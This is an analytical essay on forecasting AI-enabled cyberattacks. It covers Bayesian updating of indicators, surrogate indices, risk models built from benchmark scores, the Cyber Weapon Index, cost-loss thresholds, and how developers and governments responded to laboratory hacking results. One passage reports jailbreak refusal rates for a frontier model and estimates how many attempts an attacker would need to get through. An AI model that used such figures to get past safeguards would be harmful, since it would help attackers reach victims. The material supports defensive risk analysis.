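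The pairs support two modest conclusions. A laboratory result can arrive after the first attacks of its kind, as AISI's did in April 2026. Widespread use can also follow a result within about half a year, so an organisation that expected at least a year's warning from The Last Ones would have been unprepared in October. The pairs don't support an estimate of the average lead time or of the probability that attacks will follow the next result.

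Defining the matching real attack in advance would give better evidence, and AISI and the NCSC could do this now for Zero Energy. They could define it, for example, as an attack in which an AI agent takes over a hardened company network without human direction after the start, with confirmation from the victim. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's rollout, AISI's July estimate of the lag implies that a comparable open-weight model would arrive between early January and early April 2027, and Lyptus's figure implies late February. Peter Haigh's forecast for the NCSC allows for any time in 2027. An attack before January would suggest that attackers had gained access to a hosted model or that the lag had shortened. If a comparable open-weight model appeared on schedule but no such attack had come to light by the end of 2028, the result would count as a false alarm, judged by a deadline set beforehand.

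## How can early and late indicators be combined into one estimate?

It may take until the end of 2028 to find out whether the Zero Energy result was a false alarm, but defenders have to plan before then. They can use each indicator to raise or lower their estimate of how likely a wave of attacks is. They can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, which is simplest when written with odds. Odds compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't, so a probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9.

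new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more often the signal appears when the harm is coming than when it is not. A signal that appears before 60 percent of attack waves and in 20 percent of quiet periods has a likelihood ratio of 3.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a security team thinks there is a 10 percent chance that large agentic campaigns will begin within six months. It then sees a laboratory signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 and a misuse signal from an AI provider's records with a likelihood ratio of 4.

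| Evidence so far | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Laboratory signal | × 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Laboratory signal and an independent misuse signal | × 3 × 4 | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| Laboratory signal and a misuse signal that partly repeats it | × 3 × 2 | 6 to 9 | 40% |

The last two rows differ because the team can multiply the ratios only if each signal adds new information. Suppose the misuse signal normally appears in 80 percent of periods before large campaigns and in 20 percent of other periods, a ratio of 4. After a striking laboratory result, however, the provider searches its logs harder and finds alarming accounts in 40 percent of periods that no campaign follows, so the ratio falls to 80 to 40, or 2. The team therefore has to estimate how informative the misuse signal is given the laboratory result.

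Real indicators overlap in this way. For example, a more capable AI model can raise both its own laboratory results and the risk scores that Guru and colleagues give its malicious users, even if the attackers have not changed. Verizon's breach report included some of the same Anthropic data, so a reader who treated the two reports as separate evidence would count those accounts twice.

Treating overlapping signals as independent can make people far too confident. Five independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the probability from 10 to 96 percent. If all five were tests of the same skill in the same AI model, the probability should rise only to about 25 percent, because the last four would add almost nothing. AISI's and Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra fall between these cases, since they cover different skills but share one model, and none of them measures what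 attackers do.

The absence of a signal is also evidence. If the laboratory signal appears before 60 percent of attack waves and in 20 percent of quiet periods, it is absent before 40 percent of attack waves and in 80 percent of quiet periods, a ratio of one half. Its absence would lower the probability of an attack wave from 10 to about 5 percent. Every strong model passes a saturated test whether or not attacks are coming, so the test's ratio is close to 1 and its result provides almost no evidence either way.

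The result also depends on the starting probability, so people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the danger. With the same two overlapping signals, someone who started at 2 percent would end at 11 percent, and someone who started at 30 percent would end at 72 percent. Whether 40 percent is enough to act on depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

### Learning from outcomes that arrive late

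Ideally, analysts would estimate likelihood ratios from a long record of early signals and later harm. Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial might need many years to show whether a blood pressure drug prevents strokes, so researchers may measure blood pressure after a few months instead. An early measure that stands in for a late outcome is called a surrogate endpoint.

A surrogate is useful only if it captures the drug's effect on the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) credits the usual criterion to Prentice (1989). Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement and characteristics at the start, knowing whether the patient took the drug should not help them predict the outcome any better. Blood pressure would fail this criterion if the blood pressure drug also damaged the heart directly, because two otherwise similar patients with the same blood pressure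 would face different risks depending on whether they had taken the drug.

A treatment's whole effect on a late outcome rarely passes through one early measure, so the economist Susan Athey and her co-authors proposed combining several into a surrogate index. Researchers first use historical data to work out how the early measures predict the late outcome. They then apply that formula to the early results of a new experiment and compare the predicted outcomes with and without the treatment. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), adding more early measures makes it more plausible that the whole effect passes through them together.

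Businesses also use the method. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index of early data, weighted using what the researchers had learned from late data, with the revenue a company had actually earned after 18 months. From the second month, the effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those estimated with actual revenue. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

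*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tried the method on 200 experiments at Netflix. It concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more and shorter experiments outweighed the reliability lost by not measuring long-term effects directly.

For AI hacking, the treatment would be the release of a new AI model. The early measures could include range results, banned accounts and agents caught by decoys, and the late outcome could be the number of confirmed agentic intrusions a year later. The surrogate index depends on three assumptions, all hard to defend here.

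| Assumption | What it requires | Why AI hacking strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | The cases with and without the treatment are otherwise alike | Developers release a model to the whole world at once, so there is no similar world without it |
| Surrogacy | The treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures | A low price or weak safeguards can lead to more attacks without changing a model's test scores |
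| Comparability | Early measures predict the outcome equally well in the old and new data | New attack tools change how many attacks follow from the same score |

Comparability is probably the most fragile assumption, because attackers adapt. Suppose that in past years each ten-point rise in a test score was followed by 20 extra intrusions a month. Then someone publishes a harness like ARTEX, which lets unskilled attackers use models that only experts could direct before. The same rise might then lead to 60 extra intrusions a month, but a formula based on the old data would still predict 20.

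Attackers can make an early measure move in the wrong direction. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases customers' short-term engagement but reduces the number who stay. Similarly, if a provider tightened its safeguards and attackers moved to open-weight models, it would ban fewer accounts while attacks increased. An index fitted to treat bans as a sign of danger would then give a lower estimate of the danger.

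A common cause can also distort an index. A war, for example, might increase both malicious use of AI and intrusions that don't involve AI. Analysts who overlooked the war would overestimate how well misuse records predict intrusions.

AI hacking also has far too few cases, with only a handful of matched pairs compared with Netflix's 200 experiments. One of AISI's two range results from spring 2026 has so far been matched by an attack. Someone who began with no view about how often attacks follow such results could conclude from this only that the rate is probably between 14 and 86 percent.

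Late data can still improve the estimates gradually. Analysts can record a forecast when the early signal arrives, compare it with the incidents that come to light over the next two years, and adjust the weight given to each indicator. To do this, they need organisations to share those incidents. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked better sharing of threat information and incidents second among AI security priorities. Frameworks that connect AI capabilities to later harm were on the wider list but not in the top ten.

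### A network of causes

Without enough past cases to learn a formula, researchers can break the path from capability to harm into parts and estimate each separately. Jackson and colleagues propose doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable, or node, has several possible states, each with a probability. An arrow from one node to another means that the first node's state affects the probabilities of the second node's states.

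To build a Bayesian network, researchers start by describing an unacceptable risk, such as AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond. They split it into measurable variables, which become the network's nodes, draw arrows to show which variables influence others, and assign probabilities to each node. When researchers enter new evidence at one node, software updates the probabilities at the others. The final node could give a separate probability for each level of risk, from low, medium and high to intolerable.

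Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing. Their network includes how well AI writes, how well email filters work, and whether an employee opens a malicious email. They also collect evidence that could supply the probabilities, including a study in which a fully automated AI system persuaded 54 percent of recipients to click. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing emails persuaded 12 percent.

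A small hypothetical network shows how the parts combine. Suppose filters stop 90 percent of ordinary phishing emails and 80 percent of AI-written ones, and people click at the rates from that study.

| Kind of email | Gets past the filter | Recipient clicks | Chance that an email sent leads to a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 12% | 1.2% |
| Written by AI | 20% | 54% | 10.8% |

If AI writes half of the phishing emails, 6 percent of all phishing emails sent lead to a click. If AI writes 80 percent of them, 8.9 percent do. A filter that stopped 90 percent of the AI-written emails too would lower that to 4.6 percent, which shows the team how much a better filter would help. The team can also use the network to infer from a click whether AI wrote the email. When AI writes half the emails and an employee clicks on one, there is a 90 percent chance that AI wrote it.

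Early and late evidence can go into the same network. Laboratory tests might inform the node for writing quality, while historical counts inform the node for phishing volume. Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest using experts' estimates and treating each as if it came from a certain number of observed cases, so that it counts for less as real cases accumulate. An expert might put the success rate of some attack at 30 percent, with enough confidence to count as 20 cases. If investigators then study ten real attacks and find that six succeeded, the combined estimate is 12 out of 30, or 40 percent.

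Jackson and colleagues have not yet built a network that produces a risk estimate. They concede that there is still no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, the step that matters most for laboratory indicators. They also warn that someone must regularly review a network's structure as well as its numbers, and that the industry may exaggerate threats such as phishing in its reports to increase demand for security products.

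Experts can check a finished network by judging whether it includes the important variables and whether its arrows match how attacks unfold. Researchers can also give it only the data available before a known campaign, such as GTG-1002, and see whether it would have predicted the campaign. This second check is more demanding, but with so few campaigns to test against, a network could pass by luck or because its designers already knew what had happened.

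### From benchmark scores to dollars

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues put numbers into such networks. Many of them work for SaferAI, which studies how to manage risks from AI. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state, and estimated the yearly damage from each.

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

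They first used historical data, published case studies and expert review to build a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. For one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, they assumed that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4 percent succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. That gives 128 successful attacks and $102 million in losses a year.

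The 6.4 percent comes from multiplying the chances of each step in an attack, given that the previous step succeeded. The researchers thought, for example, that an intruder would spread to other machines 65 percent of the time and encrypt the data 80 percent of the time. The $0.8 million consists of about $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom, based on the assumption that 30 percent of victims pay an average of $550,000.

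Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with known ransomware income. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these ten groups, they would collect about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. This comparison is a useful check against late data, but it is rough because the number of criminals is also an estimate.

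The next step was to estimate how AI changes each factor. The researchers used Cybench and BountyBench as indicators. BountyBench is a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts to estimate what each factor would become if criminals had an AI model that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom the researchers approached made estimates for the ransomware scenario. For each factor and task, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. With ten factors and five tasks for each factor, one round could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

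Such work is too slow and expensive to repeat often, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Finally, a computer combined the estimates by simulation. In each run, it picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values. Many runs gave a spread of possible losses. Using one expert per run also accounts for the fact that an expert who overestimates one factor may well overestimate the others. Mixing factors from different experts would hide this correlation and make the spread too narrow.

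The estimated loss was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025, and higher still with AI that could solve every task. No single factor explained most of the increases. In the ransomware scenario, for example, the simulated experts' estimate of the most likely number of criminal groups was 10 at baseline, 12 with the October 2025 AI and 18 with the stronger AI.

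The uncertainty was much larger than these changes. The simulated experts' 90 percent range for the number of groups with the AI of the time was about 4 to 58. With everything else at the baseline, that range would put the yearly loss between $38 million and about $590 million.

AI seemed to reduce the danger in two scenarios, espionage by a top state group and ransomware against large companies. According to the simulated experts, the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's. This cut off the highest values and lowered the average, so the apparent reductions are partly a product of the method.

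The simulated experts are the weakest part of the work. In the ransomware scenario, where researchers could compare them with human experts, their probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the human experts are right, the other eight scenarios may therefore understate the danger.

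Some links between the benchmarks and the factors are also weak. The researchers tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench because it includes cryptography tasks, but conceded that payments probably have little to do with either benchmark. They assumed that criminals have full access to the AI model's abilities, which would make the estimates too high if safeguards work. They also left out any improvement in defences, which would make the estimates too high if defenders use AI well.

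The benchmarks can also become saturated, so that an AI model that barely solves all the tasks gets the same estimate as a far better one. The researchers would then need harder tasks and new expert estimates, which take weeks or months to collect, so a risk model like this can fall behind the AI it is meant to track.

The human experts considered factors that benchmarks don't measure. Some argued that the main obstacle to becoming a ransomware criminal is getting an established group to accept you, not technical skill. LockBit, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. If these experts are right, a large jump in benchmark scores might add few new attackers, although those already active could attack more often.

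### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* combines indicators much more simply, by testing AI models on two abilities and taking the plain average of the scores. Booz Allen is a US consulting company that sells cybersecurity and AI services, mainly to the US government.

index = (vulnerability research score + attack-progress score) / 2

The first score measures how well an AI model finds flaws in software without seeing the source code. The second, which Booz Allen calls the Kill Chain Attainment Score, measures how far the model gets in an attack on a test network, from breaking in to gaining full administrative control. Booz Allen repeats each test and checks the results against network traffic and security logs, so a model can't raise its score by falsely claiming success.

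The index needs no expert guesses, scores every AI model the same way and is updated as new models are released. The company first published it in September 2026 and had expanded it from 18 models to 30 by 28 October. But both scores come from laboratory tests of the same model. Averaging them adds no evidence about attackers, so the index summarizes early indicators but does not estimate harm.

An average can also hide differences that matter to defenders. Here are two invented AI models with the same index.

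| | Vulnerability research | Attack progress | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Model B | 30 | 90 | 60 |

Model A would most help a skilled group that can carry out an intrusion itself but wants unknown software flaws to get in, so software makers would need to find and repair those flaws first. Model B would most help a criminal with little skill who attacks organisations using old flaws or stolen passwords, so those organisations would need to install updates and monitor their networks. Someone who saw only the combined score of 60 would not know which threat to prepare for.

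Averaging also lets strength in one ability fully offset weakness in the other, but some attacks require both. Suppose, only for illustration, that the scores were chances of success and that an attack required both finding a new flaw and controlling the network. Models A and B would each succeed 27 percent of the time, while a model that scored 60 on both would have the same index but succeed 36 percent of the time.

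The October results include a similar case. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese AI model, raised the highest Chinese attack-progress score from 47 to 70, while the highest US score was 86. This 23-point rise added only 11.5 points to the average of the two. The model came seventh overall, but attackers can run it on their own computers, so many may find it more useful than Claude Opus 5, which came first. The index doesn't account for access, though Booz Allen discusses it in the accompanying text.

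Refusals also make scores harder to interpret. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks when Booz Allen lacked special permission from their developers. Booz Allen marks such models with an asterisk. A low attack-progress score for one of them would reflect its safeguards rather than its ability, so it would be a poor guide to what an attacker could do after bypassing those safeguards.

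Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the index, because customers who think AI attacks are dangerous and changing quickly have more reason to buy its services. The name "Cyber Weapon Index" makes a set of test scores sound like a measure of weapons. Neither is a reason to think the scores are wrong, but outside researchers should repeat the tests and check whether different weights would change the ranking.

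### Do the numbers lend false precision?

A figure such as $102 million depends on dozens of judgements, though it looks like a measurement. Critics of this kind of modelling object that multiplying expert guesses only produces another guess. Errors also multiply. If experts overestimated each of the four factors in the ransomware scenario by 50%, the estimated loss would be about five times the true figure.

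A wide range offers only limited protection, because the same experts provide it. Murray and colleagues found that some experts gave wide ranges when their answers differed from the group's, as one would hope, but others hardly did. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was only a third of it. The experts could also all agree and still be wrong.

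Jackson and colleagues reply that a network prevents false precision by giving each variable a range of possibilities instead of a single score. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and suggest using them to compare risks and set priorities. They argue that publishing specific numbers, rather than labels such as "high risk", lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

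Murray and colleagues started from a survey that gave an average ransom payment of $106,000. They treated this as a median and multiplied it by about five to get a mean of $550,000. A critic who thinks $106,000 was already the mean can redo the calculation. The expected ransom per attack then falls from $165,000 to $32,000, but the total damage falls by only 16 percent, because most of it is the cost of recovery. The number of attackers matters far more, so the two sides can focus on that instead.

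This is a good reason to show the working, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. The critics are right that nobody should treat $102 million as a forecast. But leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove the guesswork. Someone who calls a risk "high" has also made assumptions about attackers, success rates and damage, and nobody else can check them.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little specific guidance on how to present estimates so that they are useful for decisions without encouraging "premature closure around simplified risk scores". A decision-maker who gets only an average loss can't tell whether it reflects frequent small attacks or a small chance of a disaster. Murray and colleagues suggest that some decision-makers would prefer the probability that damage exceeds a certain amount, but they say their method handles rare, extreme losses poorly.

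Modellers could answer the objection better by publishing forecasts that investigators can check against late data. The ransomware baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year by a certain kind of group on a certain kind of company. If modellers published a similar figure for the coming year, with a range, investigators could later compare it with the number of cases they found, after allowing for unreported ones. A count of 300 would show that the forecast was wrong, but not which factor caused the error. If modellers also forecast the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate separately, they could find the error and correct it before the next forecast.

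## How strong must the evidence be before anyone acts?

A security team has to decide whether to act on a forecast before investigators can check it. Whether a 25 percent chance of an attack wave justifies a response depends on what the response costs and how much damage it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for such decisions, which they call the cost-loss rule. Suppose a protective measure costs C and would avert a loss of L if the attack came. A team that acts pays C whether or not the attack comes. A team that does nothing loses L if the attack comes and nothing otherwise, so its average loss is the probability of the attack, p, multiplied by L. Acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which gives the rule:

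act when p > C / L

A measure that averts a loss of 20 is therefore worth taking only when the probability is above 5 percent if it costs 1, or above 40 percent if it costs 8. The invented team described earlier started at 10 percent, rose to 25 percent after a laboratory signal and reached 57 percent after an independent misuse signal. It should have taken the cheaper measure before either signal and the more expensive one only after both.

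L is the part of the loss that the measure would prevent. If an attack would cost 40 and the measure would prevent half of that, L is 20. The rule also treats a loss of 20 as exactly 20 times as bad as a loss of 1. A large loss is disproportionately bad for a small company that a single breach could bankrupt, so such a company has reason to act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

A team can act on weaker evidence if it can stop paying when the alarm proves false. Suppose the measure that costs 8 is extra monitoring at 2 a month for four months. The team has to start now to be protected, but after a month it will know whether the attack is coming. It then pays the first 2 in either case and the other 6 only if the attack is real. Starting is worthwhile if 20p exceeds 2 + 6p, which lowers the threshold from 40 percent to about 14 percent.

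The option to wait has the opposite effect. Suppose the probability is 50 percent and the team can't recover the 8 once it is spent. Acting now averts 10 on average and costs 8, a gain of 2. If the team could wait for confirmation and still finish in time, it would spend the 8 only when the attack was real. It would then gain 12 (20 averted minus 8 spent) half the time, an average of 6, so it should wait. But if the measure takes six months to install and the attack would come in six months, waiting gains nothing, and the team should start at once.

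Organisations can take cheap or reversible measures on the basis of early, uncertain signals such as laboratory results. They should usually wait for confirmation from real attacks before taking costly ones, unless those measures take so long that waiting would make them too late. Replacing an old system that nobody can patch, for example, may take a year or more, so an organisation may have to begin while the evidence still comes mostly from laboratories.

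### Choosing where the alarm goes off

An indicator needs a threshold, the value at which it counts as a signal. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) proposed a way to choose one in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. They counted a signal as correct if a currency crisis followed within 24 months, and compared how often an indicator signalled before crises with how often it signalled at other times.

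noise-to-signal ratio = share of quiet periods with a signal / share of pre-crisis periods with a signal

The noise-to-signal ratio is the inverse of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. A useless indicator has a noise-to-signal ratio of 1, and one with a likelihood ratio of 3 has a noise-to-signal ratio of one third.

For each indicator, Kaminsky and her colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest ratio. This can be the wrong choice for a defender. Take an invented record of 400 periods, in which an attack wave followed 20 of those periods and each wave causes a loss of 20 unless the defender has acted.

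| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Noise-to-signal ratio | Total cost, measure costing 1 | Total cost, measure costing 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 8 | 76 | 0.33 | 248 | 864 |
| High | 6 | 14 | 4 | 0.04 | 290 | 360 |

The total cost is the price of acting on every signal plus the losses from the misses. A defender who never acted would lose 400. The high threshold has by far the better ratio and suits the expensive measure. But with the cheap measure, the low threshold costs less, even though 76 of its 88 signals are false. The same indicator should therefore have a different threshold for each decision that depends on it.

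Nobody can yet fill in such a table for AI hacking, because so few laboratory results have matching attacks, so developers have had to set their thresholds by judgement. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, every member firm has a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but thresholds can be difficult to set and evaluate.

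### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has two levels for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

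On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model did meet the threshold, the first to do so.

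| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's conclusion | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Isolated its tests, restricted network access, protected the model's parameters more strongly, monitored all agentic use, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new controls |
| 1 September | Meets Critical | Planned a general release with stronger safeguards, and limited advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers |
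| 3 September | | Began the rollout |

"Cannot rule out" requires much less evidence than "meets". OpenAI acted on the weaker finding, which fits the cost-loss rule because it could have undone most of the August measures if later tests had been reassuring. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, but it attributes that pause to the Hugging Face breach, so the pause shouldn't count as a response to the threshold.

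In the 25 days between the two announcements, OpenAI gathered more direct evidence. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. The model did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and, in a hardened operating system, turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

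This evidence arguably falls short of the definition, which requires exploits in "many" critical systems, because OpenAI's examples come mainly from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI applied the label anyway, which suggests that it did not choose the most convenient interpretation of its own threshold.

The decision to release the model is harder for outsiders to judge. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When OpenAI tested the model with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards), it refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has filters and account monitoring to catch what the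 model doesn't refuse, so readers can't work out from the refusal rate how often a determined attacker would get past all the safeguards.

The August announcement gave the public 27 days' notice of the rollout, with a publication delay of about a day. An organisation could use that time to tighten access to its systems or install overdue updates. But it could not tell from the announcement which kinds of software were most at risk, because OpenAI did not give its examples until 1 September, two days before the rollout.

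### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations", which it planned to run often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical capability level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the latest published version, dated 17 April, defines the critical level for hacking as the point at which a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The alert threshold is below that level, which leaves a safety buffer.

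The size of the buffer should depend on how fast models improve, because a model can score just under the alert threshold at one assessment and keep improving until the next. The developer then needs time to prepare safeguards.

safety buffer = rate of progress × (time between assessments + time to prepare)

Suppose 80 points on some test marks the dangerous level and models gain 4 points a month. If assessments take place every three months and safeguards take two months to prepare, the buffer should be 20 points, with the alert at 60. If progress doubled to 8 points a month, the buffer would have to be 40 points, though monthly assessments would reduce it to 24. The framework allows Google to test more often or move the alert threshold if fast progress makes the buffer too small.

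Google's alerts have come in the intended order, with at least two before a more serious finding. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which reproduces part of a Google document, shows that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. In October 2026, Google reported that it could not rule out that a later model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching the critical level before safeguards, according to a passage that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

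When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to update the alert threshold. This is sensible if the old threshold was too low, since an alert that every new model triggers carries no information. But the company could also raise the threshold to stop alerts it finds inconvenient. Outsiders could tell which reason applied if Google published every change along with the scores that prompted it.

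In April Google also added "tracked" levels, which an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. None of these levels covers hacking. A model that greatly helped ordinary extortionists but did not cause severe harm could therefore stay below every formal level, even though such attackers account for many of the intrusions that organisations face.

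The first version of the framework specified a more definite response to an early warning. If a model reached the thresholds before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development, or add further protocols such as more precise tests. Under the current version, an internal governance body must judge the remaining risk acceptable before an external release. That body may consider what rival models offer, since Google reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if a rival's equally capable model has few safeguards.

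Under the cost-loss rule, a rival's weak safeguards reduce L, because attackers whom Google turned away could use the rival's model instead. This reasoning is correct for each release considered separately, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, and L stays low because nobody acts. Google notes that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

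### What governments did on laboratory evidence

Governments responded to the laboratory results of 2026 mostly with advice. In April the UK government sent an open letter to business leaders. *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, an article by the trade association techUK, says the letter followed AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview was substantially better at hacking than any model it had tested before. The letter recommended the same steps as for ordinary threats, including Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme for basic protections. The techUK article also gives a doubling time of four months, so businesses could have read about the faster trend roughly a month before AISI published its full estimate.

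The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, went further the same spring. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* quotes it as writing that the assumption that attackers would lag the frontier by many months "is no longer safe", because capable models were rapidly becoming cheaper to run.

On 22 June the heads of the cyber agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) jointly warned that frontier models would fundamentally change hacking and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They urged leaders to cut unnecessary connections to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse their response to a breach.

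Events soon matched the warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* dates ARTEX's release to July, and attackers were using it by August. An organisation that acted on the day of the warning had six to ten weeks before those attacks began, and over three months before the October surge.

The timing is still only modest evidence that the agencies could forecast attacks. Their statement mentions no test result, model, type of attack or deadline, so almost any AI-assisted attack in the following year would have seemed to confirm it. AI agents had also been attacking real organisations since 2025. A forecast such as "we expect several groups to take over company networks with AI agents by the end of the year" could have been proved wrong.

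The British advice of 1 December was based much more clearly on a specific result, AISI's finding that two models had solved Zero Energy. The NCSC's Peter Haigh published the advice at the same time as the finding. Help Net Security reports that he told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to patch flaws within hours, not days. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also advised organisations to take internet-facing systems offline or replace them if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them, and until then to assume that someone may already have broken in.

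Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of the advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Familiar advice is easier to justify on uncertain evidence because it also works against attackers who don't use AI. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote-access services. Suppose a measure costs 1 a year but saves 0.6 a year by preventing ordinary attacks, for a net cost of 0.4. If it would also prevent a loss of 20 from AI attacks, a 2 percent annual chance of those attacks is enough to justify it.

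Some of the advice carries more risk. Installing an update can interrupt a service or break something, and Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that the NCSC told organisations to plan for those trade-offs. The NCSC recommended using automatic updates that need no restart where suppliers offer them, and updating internet-facing systems first.

The cost-loss rule shows why those systems come first. Suppose installing an update untested has a 1 percent chance of causing an outage that costs 5, for an average cost of 0.05. Testing it for a week would avoid that cost but leave the flaw open. If an internet-facing server had a 2 percent chance of a breach costing 20 during that week, the delay would cost 0.4 on average, so the company should install the update at once. If a machine deep inside the network had a 0.1 percent chance of an equally costly breach, the delay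 would cost 0.02 on average, so testing first would be better.

### Did anyone respond in time?

Governments have started to spend money. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* lists £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the economy. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*, an NCSC official said the government was using frontier models to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

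There is much less evidence that companies responded. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, complained in the autumn that organisations had for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap". Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* quotes a speech in which he warned that leaders might one day have to explain that they had seen the warning signs and still made the wrong choices. These are the impressions of an official who wants organisations to spend more, and they don't measure what organisations did after the warnings.

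The NCSC's annual figures don't measure whether warnings change anything either. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Its Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations that they might have been compromised. These figures all count attacks or suspected attacks. The NCSC could measure a warning's effect by scanning the same internet-facing systems before and after it and comparing how quickly their owners installed updates.

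How fast an organisation must act depends on how soon the harm would come. A software update, for example, has to be installed before the first attack on the flaw it fixes. Among flaws with public demonstration code, most of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw came within two days of the code's release. An update installed within a few hours of the release would be in time for many of those attacks, but one installed a week later would be too late for most.

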